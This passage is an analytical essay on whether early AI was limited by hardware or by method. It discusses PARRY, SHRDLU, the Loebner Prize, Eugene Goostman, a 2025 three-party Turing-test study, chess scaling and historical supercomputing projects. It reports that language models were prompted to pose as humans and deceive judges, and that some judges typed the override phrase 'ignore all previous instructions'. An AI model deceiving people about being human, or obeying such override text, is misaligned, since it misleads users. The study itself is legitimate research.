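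Running PARRY a thousand times faster would not have changed its lists of replies or how it chose among them. But the speed of the available computers may have influenced its design. Colby's group wanted the program to reply in real time to anything an interviewer typed, and pattern matching was a practical way to do that. With a faster machine, they could have tried a more thorough analysis of each sentence, if they had known of one that could handle unrestricted conversation.

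### SHRDLU

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which he wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, did much more with what people typed. It held conversations about a simulated table of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and could move them with a simulated arm. It ran on the AI laboratory's PDP computers and usually answered within seconds.

Suppose a user types "Put the small pyramid on the cube in the box." This could mean that a pyramid standing on a cube should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go on top of a cube already in the box. The program parses both readings and searches the scene for the objects each one describes. If one small pyramid is standing on a cube and there is no cube in the box, only the first reading makes sense. The program plans the movements, clears anything in the way, moves the pyramid and prints "OK". If the user asks why it moved another block, it can look up the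 purpose in its record of the plan and answer that it was making room.

Bar-Hillel had said that a machine would need a universal encyclopedia to choose the right meaning of "pen". SHRDLU could handle such ambiguities because it had a complete encyclopedia of its world, which contained only a table and some toys. It could also draw simple conclusions from what a user told it, as Weizenbaum had wanted. A user could say which blocks he owned and later ask whether he owned anything in the box. But "own" had no connection with buying, lending or stealing, because none of these happened on the table. A question about dogs or the weather would fail at the first unfamiliar word.

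We know less about how well SHRDLU worked than its fame suggests. The evidence is mostly one long dialogue that Winograd published himself. In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, he said he had worked through this dialogue line by line. He said the program would probably have handled a question close to one in the dialogue, but nobody tried to make it good enough for a stranger to use.

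On a machine a thousand times faster, the same program would have talked about the same blocks with less delay. The extra speed could have supported a larger scene, but not as large as we might expect. Suppose that a question involves three objects and the program tries every combination. With ten objects on the table it has

$$10^3 = 1{,}000$$

combinations to check. With a hundred objects it has

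$$100^3 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

so the thousandfold gain in speed is used up when the scene becomes ten times as large. A better search could avoid much of this work. But someone would still have to write down what all the new objects are and what people do with them, and Cyc later showed how long that takes. Winograd eventually gave up on the approach and, by the mid-1980s, argued that programs of this sort could not understand language at all.

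### Quillian's twenty words

Ross Quillian's language program of the 1960s is the best case for the view that a lack of compute held back early AI. It reportedly had a vocabulary of only about twenty words because no more would fit in memory.

Quillian stored each word's meaning as links to the other words in its definition. To compare two words, the program followed the links outwards from both until the two searches met. Given "nurse" and "wound", it might go from "nurse" to someone who looks after people who are hurt, and from "wound" to a part of the body that is hurt. The searches would meet at "hurt", and the program would write a sentence or two explaining the connection. Storing meanings this way uses a lot of memory, because every word in a definition needs its own entry and links.

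If twenty definitions filled the 32,768 words of memory available to users of ELIZA's machine, each definition would take up about 1,600 words. A PDP-10 program with the maximum memory would have room for about 160 definitions, and a machine with a thousand times the original memory would have room for 20,000, enough for most ordinary conversation. Memory therefore limited this program.

Quillian could in principle have kept the other definitions on tape or disk and fetched them as needed. The program would have been slower but would have had a larger vocabulary, and he could have demonstrated it on a few difficult examples. But a larger vocabulary also makes the search harder. Because of the combinatorial explosion, the program would have found many connections that nobody would think worth mentioning.

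Even with 20,000 words, Quillian's program could have explained how two of them were related but could not have held a conversation. His case shows that a lack of computer memory could stop researchers from finding out whether a promising method worked on a realistic scale. ELIZA and PARRY had room for more keywords and replies, but with these additions they would still have been matching patterns.

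### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner began sponsoring a yearly contest based on Turing's test. He offered 100,000 dollars and a gold medal for the first program whose replies judges could not tell from a person's, and a smaller prize each year for the most human-like entry. In the first contests, each program had to discuss only one subject, which its author chose, and the judges were supposed to keep to it.

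The first winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its subject, and five of the ten judges took it for a person. Because the conversation was supposed to be whimsical, a judge couldn't count an irrelevant answer to a plain question as a mistake, so the program had much the same protection as PARRY. Three judges also mistook a woman answering questions about Shakespeare for a computer, and at least one thought that no human being could know so much about him.

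In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) argued that the Loebner competition had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful result, and that it was the wrong kind of contest for the technology of the time. Turing's test was difficult because the judge could raise almost any subject, and restricting the subject removed that difficulty. When every entry is far from passing, a prize for the most human-like one can easily go to the program that best hides its limitations. Loebner replied that the contest measured the state of the art, according to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016).

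The organisers later dropped the restriction on subjects, but the programs still relied on disguise. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes two later winners. Converse, the 1997 winner, gave strong opinions about a lesbian couple whom President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. The 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island. A programmer can write a human-sounding opinion on the news the same morning, and a stranded girl has a good reason to keep talking about her own troubles.

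The same article mentions that the rules controlled typing speed, because typing too fast would reveal that a program was writing the replies. By the 1990s, then, the organisers had to slow the replies down. Speed was not the main obstacle to conversation, since the programmers had no method for using the spare computing time to produce more sensible replies.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen had been developing it since 2001. It played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine who spoke English as a second language. At an event at the Royal Society in London, 10 of 30 judges took it for the human after five-minute conversations. In its announcement, the university called the program a "supercomputer", although it was a chatbot that ran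 on ordinary computers.

The organisers, led by Kevin Warwick, argued that the judges had been free to ask anything and that the program had fooled more than 30 per cent of them. But Turing had not offered that figure as a pass mark. The program had also fooled 29 per cent of the judges at a similar event in 2012, a difference of one or two judges, and nobody called that result a pass.

Thirty judges are too few to settle the matter. A program that fooled a quarter of judges in the long run would still have about a one in five chance of fooling ten or more out of thirty.

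Critics also objected that the character gave judges two reasons to forgive bad answers, since a boy of 13 may not know much and someone writing in a foreign language may misunderstand a question. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, tried a version of the program online and asked it questions that a five-year-old could answer in his own language. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it avoided the question. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4" and suggested three.

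These wrong answers came immediately, from a machine thousands of times as fast as the PDP-10 on which Colby ran PARRY. Between 1971 and 2014, the computers available to chatbot authors sped up by much more than the thousandfold increase we have been imagining. Programs that relied on patterns and prepared replies still failed on simple questions that no one had anticipated.

### ELIZA against the language models

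In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025), two researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested ELIZA and modern language models under the same conditions. They recruited 126 of the university's students, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which typically had eight messages each.

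Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, played in two versions. One version received little more than an instruction to convince the judge that it was human, plus some facts about the game and recent news. The other also received a "persona", a page of directions to write like a 19-year-old who is shy, knows internet slang, gives very short answers and doesn't know much about the world. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, played without the persona. The table shows how often judges chose each machine as the human.

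| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges in both groups picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. The students picked LLaMa slightly less than half the time, while the Prolific workers picked it well over half the time.

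The two groups give us one replication within the same study. Other researchers had run three-party tests with older language models, and Jones and Bergen report that judges in those tests identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. In their own earlier experiment, each judge spoke to only one partner, and judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54 per cent of cases. That test is easier for the machine because the judge has nobody to compare it with.

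The researchers delayed every machine's replies to imitate reading, thinking and typing, so no system could gain from answering quickly. Their formula would delay a 30-character reply to a 30-character message by about 11 seconds, plus a short random pause. The ELIZA they tested was a modern copy written in Python and run on 2020s hardware, and judges still identified the human in 77 per cent of its games.

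The language models' success doesn't show whether early programs lacked computing power or the right method, because the models differ from ELIZA in both, and in the amount of text they learned from. ELIZA's result is more useful because the program ran its 1960s method and script on hardware six decades newer and was still easy to distinguish from a person.

### What ELIZA's score says about the test

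ELIZA had only a few dozen keywords, so it is also surprising that it won almost a quarter of its games. If judges had either recognised ELIZA with certainty or guessed at random, they would have had to guess in 46 per cent of the games to produce this result. Some judges probably were careless, but the researchers read the judges' reasons and found that many had chosen ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One judge said it had been sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude.

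ELIZA may have benefited from the existence of ChatGPT and similar systems. People in 2025 expected a machine to be polite, fluent and well informed, so a witness who ignored their questions and answered with questions of its own seemed more like an annoyed human. In 1991 a judge had taken a woman for a computer because she knew too much about Shakespeare. In the 2025 test, lack of knowledge was among the best clues that a witness was human. Scores on this test therefore depend on what the judges believe about machines at the time, so we can't safely compare scores from different decades.

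ELIZA's result also makes Eugene Goostman's less impressive. If ELIZA's true rate was 23 per cent, it would have about a one in seven chance of fooling ten or more judges out of thirty. This assumes that the Royal Society judges were as easy to fool as those in 2025, which nobody knows. Even so, the 30 per cent figure is close to the score of a program that Weizenbaum wrote to show how simple such programs are.

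GPT-4o's score is a more serious problem for the test. GPT-4o can explain a joke, translate a letter or write a working program, and ELIZA can do none of these, yet Jones and Bergen found no significant difference between their scores. The persona, about a page of instructions on how to sound like a teenager, raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent without any change to the model or its training. The researchers accept that the test measures how human a system seems, and that intelligence is only one part of this.

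They don't think the persona was just a trick. A machine in the three-party test has to seem more human than an actual person answering the same judge, and they argue that slang and short answers alone could not achieve this. ELIZA partly supports their argument, since it also gave short, evasive answers and usually lost. But the persona worked partly as the disguises of PARRY and Eugene Goostman had, by presenting the judge with a character who could not be expected to know much.

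The judges also made the test easier to pass than it had to be. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they wrote something strange to see how the witness would react, or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few of them did either.

Weizenbaum had suggested a better question in 1966, when he wrote that the crucial test of understanding was whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he is told. A judge could tell a witness that the spare key is in the blue tin and that the tin is in the car, and then ask where to look for the key. ELIZA has no rule for connecting the two statements. GPT-4o would answer correctly, even though the judges in 2025 rejected it as often as they rejected ELIZA.

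## Where faster machines helped and where they did not

Researchers never tried most early AI programs again on better hardware. But a few fields got much faster machines before 1990 or soon after, and the Japanese and American governments paid for some of these machines specifically to advance AI. We can treat these cases as rough experiments, although methods and knowledge usually improved along with the speed.

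Extra speed helps only if a program has a use for it. Around 1950 Turing wrote a procedure for playing chess and had to carry it out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes per move. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) repeats an estimate that a computer of 2017 would choose each move in less than five milliseconds. But the procedure looks only two moves ahead on any machine, so the modern computer would choose the same weak moves faster. Later chess programs could use extra speed to look further ahead, and chess became the clearest case of faster machines helping.

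### Chess

Chess players have numerical ratings, known as Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points a game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 per cent.

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) charted the ratings of chess programs, which rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Over the same period, the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. He attributed most of the improvement to this growth, and some to good ideas found by trial and error, to stored openings and endings, and to careful adjustment of how the programs scored positions.

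Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings and speeds of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people up to 2006 and games between computers after that. They fitted a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of the number of positions examined, and found that each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 rating points. The Deep Blue team had used a similar figure, 200 points, when it planned the hardware to beat Kasparov.

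A ten-million-fold increase is seven tenfold increases, so by the fitted line it should be worth

$$7 \times 242 = 1{,}694$$

points, out of the 1,900 or so that programs gained between 1956 and 1997. By the Deep Blue team's figure, it should be worth 1,400. Either way, speed seems to account for most of the improvement.

However, the fitted line may overstate the effect of faster machines. Thompson and colleagues report that computing power "explains" 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings, which means only that the ratings lie close to the line. In their data, computing power grew about tenfold every seven years. Suppose that every seven years, faster machines added 142 points and better programming added 100. Every rating would then lie exactly on a line that rises by 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Computing power would "explain" 100 per cent of the variation,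 although better programming had produced about 40 per cent of the gain.

The researchers argue that computing power caused the progress, citing statistics, engineers' own experiments, and the large sums people spent on faster machines because they expected better results. They say their figures implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

A cleaner test keeps the program fixed and changes only how much it searches. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes such a test on a modern program that learned by playing against itself. The program's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, so search alone added nearly 1,600 points. The gains diminished as search increased, with the last tenfold increase adding only 137 points.

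In the same work, a smaller program trained to imitate the larger one reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches a move, while the larger program reached about 3,114 with 10,000. Better judgement of positions therefore outweighed a tenfold difference in searches, although each search by the smaller program takes less computation.

Deep Blue had both speed and knowledge. It lost to Kasparov by 4 points to 2 in 1996 and won by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the 1997 version examined 200 million positions a second, twice as many as its predecessor. Doubling the speed should add about 73 rating points by the fitted line. The change in score corresponds to about 180 rating points, but two six-game matches are too few to tell whether the extra 100 came from better programming or luck.

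People had also put a great deal of chess knowledge into Deep Blue. It judged positions by about 8,000 features, such as whether a player still had both bishops, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) reports that four grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions by hand, and that the machine had a database of exact results for every position with five pieces left. Its designers used a lot of both search and human knowledge, although Sutton used Deep Blue as an example of search defeating human knowledge.

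A faster program did not always beat a slower one either. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that a prototype of Deep Blue lost to the commercial program Fritz at the 1995 world computer championship despite having far more computing power. That was a single game, and Deep Fritz is a stronger example. It beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 while examining only 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. By the fitted line, the lower speed was a handicap of about 340 points, which Deep Fritz made up for with better rules for choosing which moves to examine.

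Faster machines and better methods could partly substitute for each other in chess, but only because programmers had a basic method that worked. Shannon described it in 1950, and every later increase in speed made programs that used it play better.

### Go, weather and oil

Thompson and colleagues made the same comparison in four other fields.

| Field | Result of ten times the computing power | Variation "explained" | Data points |
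|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% | 18 to 22 for each forecast length |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

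The last two results are weak. The researchers went through about 200 papers on proteins but could work out the computing power for only five systems, two of which were versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which also used new methods. For oil, they planned to study four companies but kept only BP. Two of the others had too few data points, and the researchers did not trust the figures for Chevron, whose success rate jumped between 0 and 100 per cent.

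Weather forecasting is the best example of a field that had a method but lacked computing speed. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks and use the equations of physics to calculate how each block affects its neighbours. Smaller blocks give a more accurate picture, but halving their length, width and height takes about eight times as much computation. Forecasters can test whether a faster computer would help by letting a calculation that normally has to finish in an hour run for two, then checking whether the forecast improves. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit.

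No early conversation program could have been tested this way. ELIZA would have finished its reply almost at once and left the rest of the second hour unused.

Go is closer to the problems of early AI, because for decades nobody knew how to judge a position well. Computing power explains only about half of the variation in the strength of Go programs. A new search method in 2006 brought a large improvement. AlphaGo later succeeded partly because of its hardware, as well as its neural networks. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that it had 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

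### Harpy, a slow program that worked

Speech recognition produced the kind of program we should look for under the slow-program argument. In 1971 ARPA began a five-year project to build systems that could understand connected speech. It asked for a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with errors of meaning in fewer than 10 per cent of sentences, and allowed about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. A PDP-10 with the KA10 processor would have needed 13 minutes to run that many instructions. ARPA was therefore willing to count a program as a success even if it was too slow to use on the machines of the time.

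Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre described in his 1976 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, met the target. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, understood about 95 per cent of the test sentences, and needed about 28 million instructions per second of speech. On a KA10 it ran about 80 times slower than real time, so a three-second sentence took about four minutes.

Before processing any speech, Harpy combined its grammar with the pronunciations of its words into a single network of about 15,000 states. Every path through the network was a sentence that the grammar allowed. Harpy then compared a recording with the network, one short piece of sound at a time. At each step it kept the paths that matched almost as well as the best one and dropped the others. This method, now called beam search, can lose the right sentence if its first word is unclear, but it avoids most of the combinatorial explosion.

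Harpy would have given the same answers in real time on a machine 80 times as fast. The slow machine limited its usefulness but did not stop Lowerre from showing that the method worked. Nobody demonstrated a slow but sensible conversation program, although the same laboratories had the same computers and funder.

Faster hardware alone could not have turned Harpy into a conversation program. It recognised only sentences that fitted a narrow grammar, mostly requests for information about documents. In ordinary conversation almost any word can come next, so Harpy's network of possible sentences would have been enormous, and the program would still have needed a way to work out a reply.

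The other systems in the project show that more computation did not always mean better results. Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, compared them in 1977. Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, had the same vocabulary as Harpy and used about three times as much computation, but understood fewer sentences. Its design was more elaborate, with separate modules for sounds, words and grammar that generated hypotheses and checked them against one another. HWIM, from Bolt Beranek and Newman, used about 18 times as much computation as Harpy and understood 44 per cent of sentences, though its task was harder because its grammar allowed many more words at each point.

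### Seeing and reading

In his 1998 paper, Moravec listed what thirty years of research had shown computers could see at different speeds.

| Speed | What a program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | follow a white line or a white spot against a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | follow complicated patches of grey, as guided bombs and early self-driving vans did |
| 100 MIPS | follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads |
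| 1,000 MIPS | build a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Researchers had also shown programs that could find objects in a bin of jumbled parts (last row), but these took about an hour at 10 MIPS. A 10,000-MIPS machine would complete the same 36 billion or so instructions in about 3.6 seconds. For this task, researchers clearly had a method before they had a computer fast enough to make it practical.

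Reading printed text followed a similar course. At the end of the 1980s, as widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, programs appeared that could read most printed and typewritten pages. Their programmers had written detectors for the parts of letters by hand. After computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs of the late 1990s learned everything that way.

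These dates fit badly with Moravec's claim that AI programs were stuck at 1 MIPS until 1990. If 10-MIPS computers were widely available by the end of the 1980s, some researchers must have had them. His figure describes a cheap computer of 1990, not the best one a laboratory could buy.

The scale also records only which programs worked on which machines, not how much computing power each task needs, so a better method could move a task to a lower row. And methods changed from one row to the next. Moravec wrote that the best 1-MIPS programs were carefully written by hand to waste nothing, while a 100-MIPS program could compare its input with a wide range of hypotheses, using so many adjustable settings that a learning program set them better than a person could. Speech recognition changed in the same way. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II (1992) ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS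 of special circuitry. It could understand any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

The progress in vision and speech supports Moravec's view that computing power and performance rose together. It doesn't show that computing power alone was enough, since the later programs also had new methods and, in speech, far more data.

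### Japan's Fifth Generation

The Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 at a new Tokyo institute called ICOT, was the most direct attempt to advance AI by building faster machines. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at 54 billion yen, or about 417 million dollars, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

The project used logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. Its planners measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one use of a rule. For example, a computer can infer that Anna is Ben's parent from "Anna is Ben's mother" and "a mother is a parent". A typical workstation at the start of the project performed about 100,000 inferences a second. The planners wanted between 100 million and a billion, or 1,000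 to 10,000 times as many.

The project reached the lower end of this range. In *Report on ICOT*, one of several outside evaluations, Stickel (1992) confirmed that the institute had built machines with hundreds of processors and achieved its goal of 100 million inferences a second. Feigenbaum, who surveyed the project with Howard Shrobe in 1993, put the figure at 150 million. The unit may have changed, since Tärnlund remarked in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that these inferences "may not quite be the original LIPS". But he called the machines brilliant results. The *Evaluation Report* (1992) said that some programs ran almost *n* times as fast on *n* processors.

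The project did not produce computers that could understand people. Its applications never got beyond demonstrations, according to Feigenbaum, and the Japanese computer companies lost interest. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that people who had once called the project reckless now criticised it for failing to achieve its grand goals. His remark appeared in a *New York Times* report of June 1992, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

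Some of the commercial failure had nothing to do with AI. Stickel blamed the decision to build processors specifically for one programming language. Few people would buy them, while makers of ordinary processors could use their mass-market income to make theirs faster.

McCarthy had predicted that the project's hardware would fare better than its work on intelligence in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), about a book that urged the United States to compete with Japan. He wrote that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would probably succeed. But some of the project's other goals, such as common-sense reasoning, needed scientific discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense and was told "no-one".

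McCarthy's prediction is better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards, because he made it nine years before the project ended. But the project is a poor test of what speed could do for common sense. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported specialists' view that it had moved away from artificial intelligence towards parallel processing and logic programming. If nobody wrote common-sense programs for the machines, we can't conclude much from the machines' lack of common sense.

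### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme is a better test because it paid for fast hardware and AI programs together. It ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about a billion dollars. According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, DARPA wanted a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles, all of which would depend on expert systems.

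The expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second, which was 15 times as many rules and at least 120 times the speed. The hardware was developed, but nobody managed to build the large expert systems. Adding rules produced a combinatorial explosion, and nobody found a practical way to write down an expert's knowledge on that scale.

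Mycin shows how large the second problem was. It had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take

$$\frac{30{,}000}{475} \times 20 \approx 1{,}260$$

person-years, and a faster processor would hardly reduce this. DARPA knew that it had to speed up the writing of rules and hired two companies to build general tools for it, but by 1987 its managers were already lowering their expectations.

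The self-driving vehicle's cameras and programs could usually tell the road from the dirt beside it, but shadows, low sun, patches of fresh asphalt and mud on the road caused errors, so the system could work one day and fail the next. More speed would have helped, because its computers could handle only small, black-and-white pictures as it drove. But its builders also relied on shortcuts such as assuming that the ground was flat, and one program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads and could not be tested even in a car park.

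*ARPA and SCI* concludes that AI at the time had far too little computing power to do anything useful, and lacked methods that could have used more. Of the two formulas at the start, the product fits the vehicle better than the minimum does, because either more computing power or better methods would have helped. The minimum is the better fit for the expert systems, since more speed changed almost nothing.

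The programme also had successes. DART, a planning system that grew out of it, helped organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War and reportedly saved more money than the whole programme had cost. Transport planning suits a computer because the facts are mostly lists of cargo, vehicles and dates, and a planner can check whether a schedule works.

### The Connection Machine

Strategic Computing also supported the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis designed for AI as a student at MIT. The largest versions, from 1986 and 1987, had 65,536 very simple processors that all carried out the same instruction at once on different data. Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, gave or sold smaller versions of the second model, the CM-2, to several AI laboratories.

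Moravec tried one with 4,096 processors in 1992, during a sabbatical at the company. He adapted a robot program that combined sensor readings into a map, and tried half a dozen ways of fitting it to the machine. As he told Hanson in 1998, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it. His program used two grids that had to be lined up again and again, and the processors spent much of their time passing data between them. The workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done as well. He said other users had the same experience, and the machines in AI laboratories got very little use.

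A simple calculation shows why thousands of processors can achieve so little. Suppose that 90 per cent of a job can be divided equally among 4,096 processors, while the other 10 per cent takes as long as before because of delays that extra processors can't reduce. The whole job then runs

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/4{,}096} \approx 10$$

times as fast as on one processor. To do better, the programmer has to find a procedure with less waiting, which is a problem of method.

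This case supports Moravec's reply to Hanson. Hanson had thought that AI researchers used Connection Machines before 1990, which would have given some of them far more than 1 MIPS. Moravec answered that a machine's advertised power was very different from the power a program could actually use. But the case also weakens the claim that early AI needed only more hardware, because Moravec's own program could not make good use of 4,096 processors.

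### Did speed help only where people expected it to?

Moravec's examples of progress were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. In the same 1998 exchange, Hanson objected that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought slow computers were holding back progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much their programs knew. If they were right, Moravec's examples show that faster computers helped where speed was the limit, but are weak evidence about the rest of AI.

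Moravec replied with his argument about unconscious thought, which gives a reason to expect speed to matter elsewhere. But he did not name a field that people thought lacked knowledge and that improved when computers got faster.

The Loebner Prize gives Hanson some support. By Moravec's figures, an AI researcher's typical computer went from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 500 in 1998. Machine reading and speech recognition improved greatly in those years, while the prize-winning conversation programs still depended on whimsy and invented characters. The comparison is uneven, because large companies and universities worked on speech, while mostly hobbyists and small firms entered the contest.

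Besides remarking that the Fifth Generation's speed had brought little, Duch listed problems that he doubted speed or memory would solve, including how to represent complicated knowledge, time and space, and how to build a store of common sense. He called speed one necessary condition and "proper structure" the other. He wrote that the right structure was fairly simple for chess, more complex for Go and more complex still for everyday thinking. The figures from Thompson and colleagues fit his ranking of chess and Go, since computing power accounts for much less of the variation in Go than in chess.

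Moravec could still argue that every trial used too little computing power. The table compares the machines with his estimate of 100 million MIPS for a human brain. The Fifth Generation figure assumes, as the project's planners did, that one inference takes 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, which probably overstates the machine's speed.

| Machine | Approximate speed | Share of Moravec's figure for the brain |
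|---|---|---|
| CM-2 with 4,096 processors, as Moravec used it | 40 MIPS | 1/2,500,000 |
| Typical AI researcher's computer, 1998 | 500 MIPS | 1/200,000 |
| Fifth Generation machine, 1992 | 15,000 to 150,000 MIPS | 1/7,000 to 1/700 |
| Deep Blue, for chess only | 3 million MIPS | 1/33 |

If conversation needs anything like a whole brain's worth of computing, no machine in the table could have managed it, and we can't learn from the failures whether a larger one would have. Moravec made a similar point about the 1960s, when governments spent heavily on automatic translation. He said the gap in computing power was too large for even that money to close.

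But Moravec also claimed that AI programs improve at about the same pace as researchers get faster hardware. If so, extra speed should bring visible gains before a machine matches a brain. Chess programs improved with every tenfold increase in speed, starting when they played like beginners, and vision programs progressed from following white lines to following roads long before they could see as people do. If conversation programs could have used the extra speed, they should also have improved as computers went from 1 to 500 MIPS, perhaps by remembering a little more of what the user had said or making fewer absurd replies. The programs of the 1990s could store longer lists of prepared answers, but they did not get steadily better at drawing conclusions from what people told them. This suggests that their programmers had no method that more computing power could improve.

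## Whether today's methods would have worked on old machines

We can imagine running ELIZA or PARRY on a machine a thousand times faster, but we can also imagine running a modern conversation program on an old computer such as a PDP-10. If the modern program would have worked, the machines of the 1970s were good enough and researchers lacked the right methods. If not, researchers would have needed bigger machines even if they had known today's methods.

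The answer depends heavily on whether the old computer has to train the program or only run it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts slightly after each batch of examples. A finished model works through its parameters once for every token it writes. Training takes more computation per token and repeats it for every token in a huge collection of text.

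### Language models on old computers

Hobbyists have shown that very old machines can run modern language models if the models are small enough. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how the company bought a Pentium II computer with 128 megabytes of memory on eBay for £118.88. The engineers adapted llama2.c, a program of about 700 lines by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that runs models built like Meta's Llama 2, and compiled it with a 26-year-old compiler.

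Yeo (2025) ran the same family of models under MS-DOS on older and newer PCs. Hackaday's *LLM Ported To The C64, Kinda* (2025) describes a version for the Commodore 64, an 8-bit home computer from 1982, but it needs 2 megabytes of extra memory. Another developer fitted a much smaller model into an unmodified Commodore 64 by writing it in assembly language, as adunk reports in *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*.

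| Computer | Parameters | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, 1 MHz | 25,000 | about 1/60 | adunk |
| 486, 66 MHz | 260,000 | 2.08 | Yeo |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz (1996) | 15 million | 0.43 | Yeo |
| Pentium II | 260,000 | 39.31 | EXO Labs |
| Pentium II | 15 million | 1.03 | EXO Labs |
| Pentium II | 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimate) | EXO Labs |

Second-hand reports differ slightly. For example, Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II* gives 35.9 tokens a second for the 260,000-parameter model. The speed in words is lower than in tokens, especially for the smallest models, which split most words into several tokens.

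None of the models that people have run in full on these machines can hold an ordinary conversation. The 25,000-parameter model on the Commodore 64 manages greetings and little more. The models with 260,000 and 15 million parameters were trained on simple children's stories, so they can continue a story but can't answer a question about the weather.

The billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2 1B, can answer everyday questions and follow a short conversation, though it makes many factual mistakes. It did not fit in the Pentium II's memory, so EXO Labs estimated its speed by running a piece of it and measuring how fast the disk could supply the rest. At the estimated 0.0093 tokens a second, a 20-token reply would take 36 minutes. In 1998 the Loebner Prize went to a program that posed as a girl on a desert island. If the estimate is right, a home computer from that year could have given far more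 sensible answers, but each would have taken about half an hour.

The same model could in principle have run in 1975. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 billion operations. A KL10 doing a million a second would need about 33 minutes. If the program read a question of ten tokens and wrote a reply of twenty, it would take

$$30 \times 2{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 60{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

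or about 17 hours. At one byte each, the parameters would fill eight disk drives of 125 megabytes, and fetching them from disk again and again might double the time. A laboratory could have put up with that for a demonstration.

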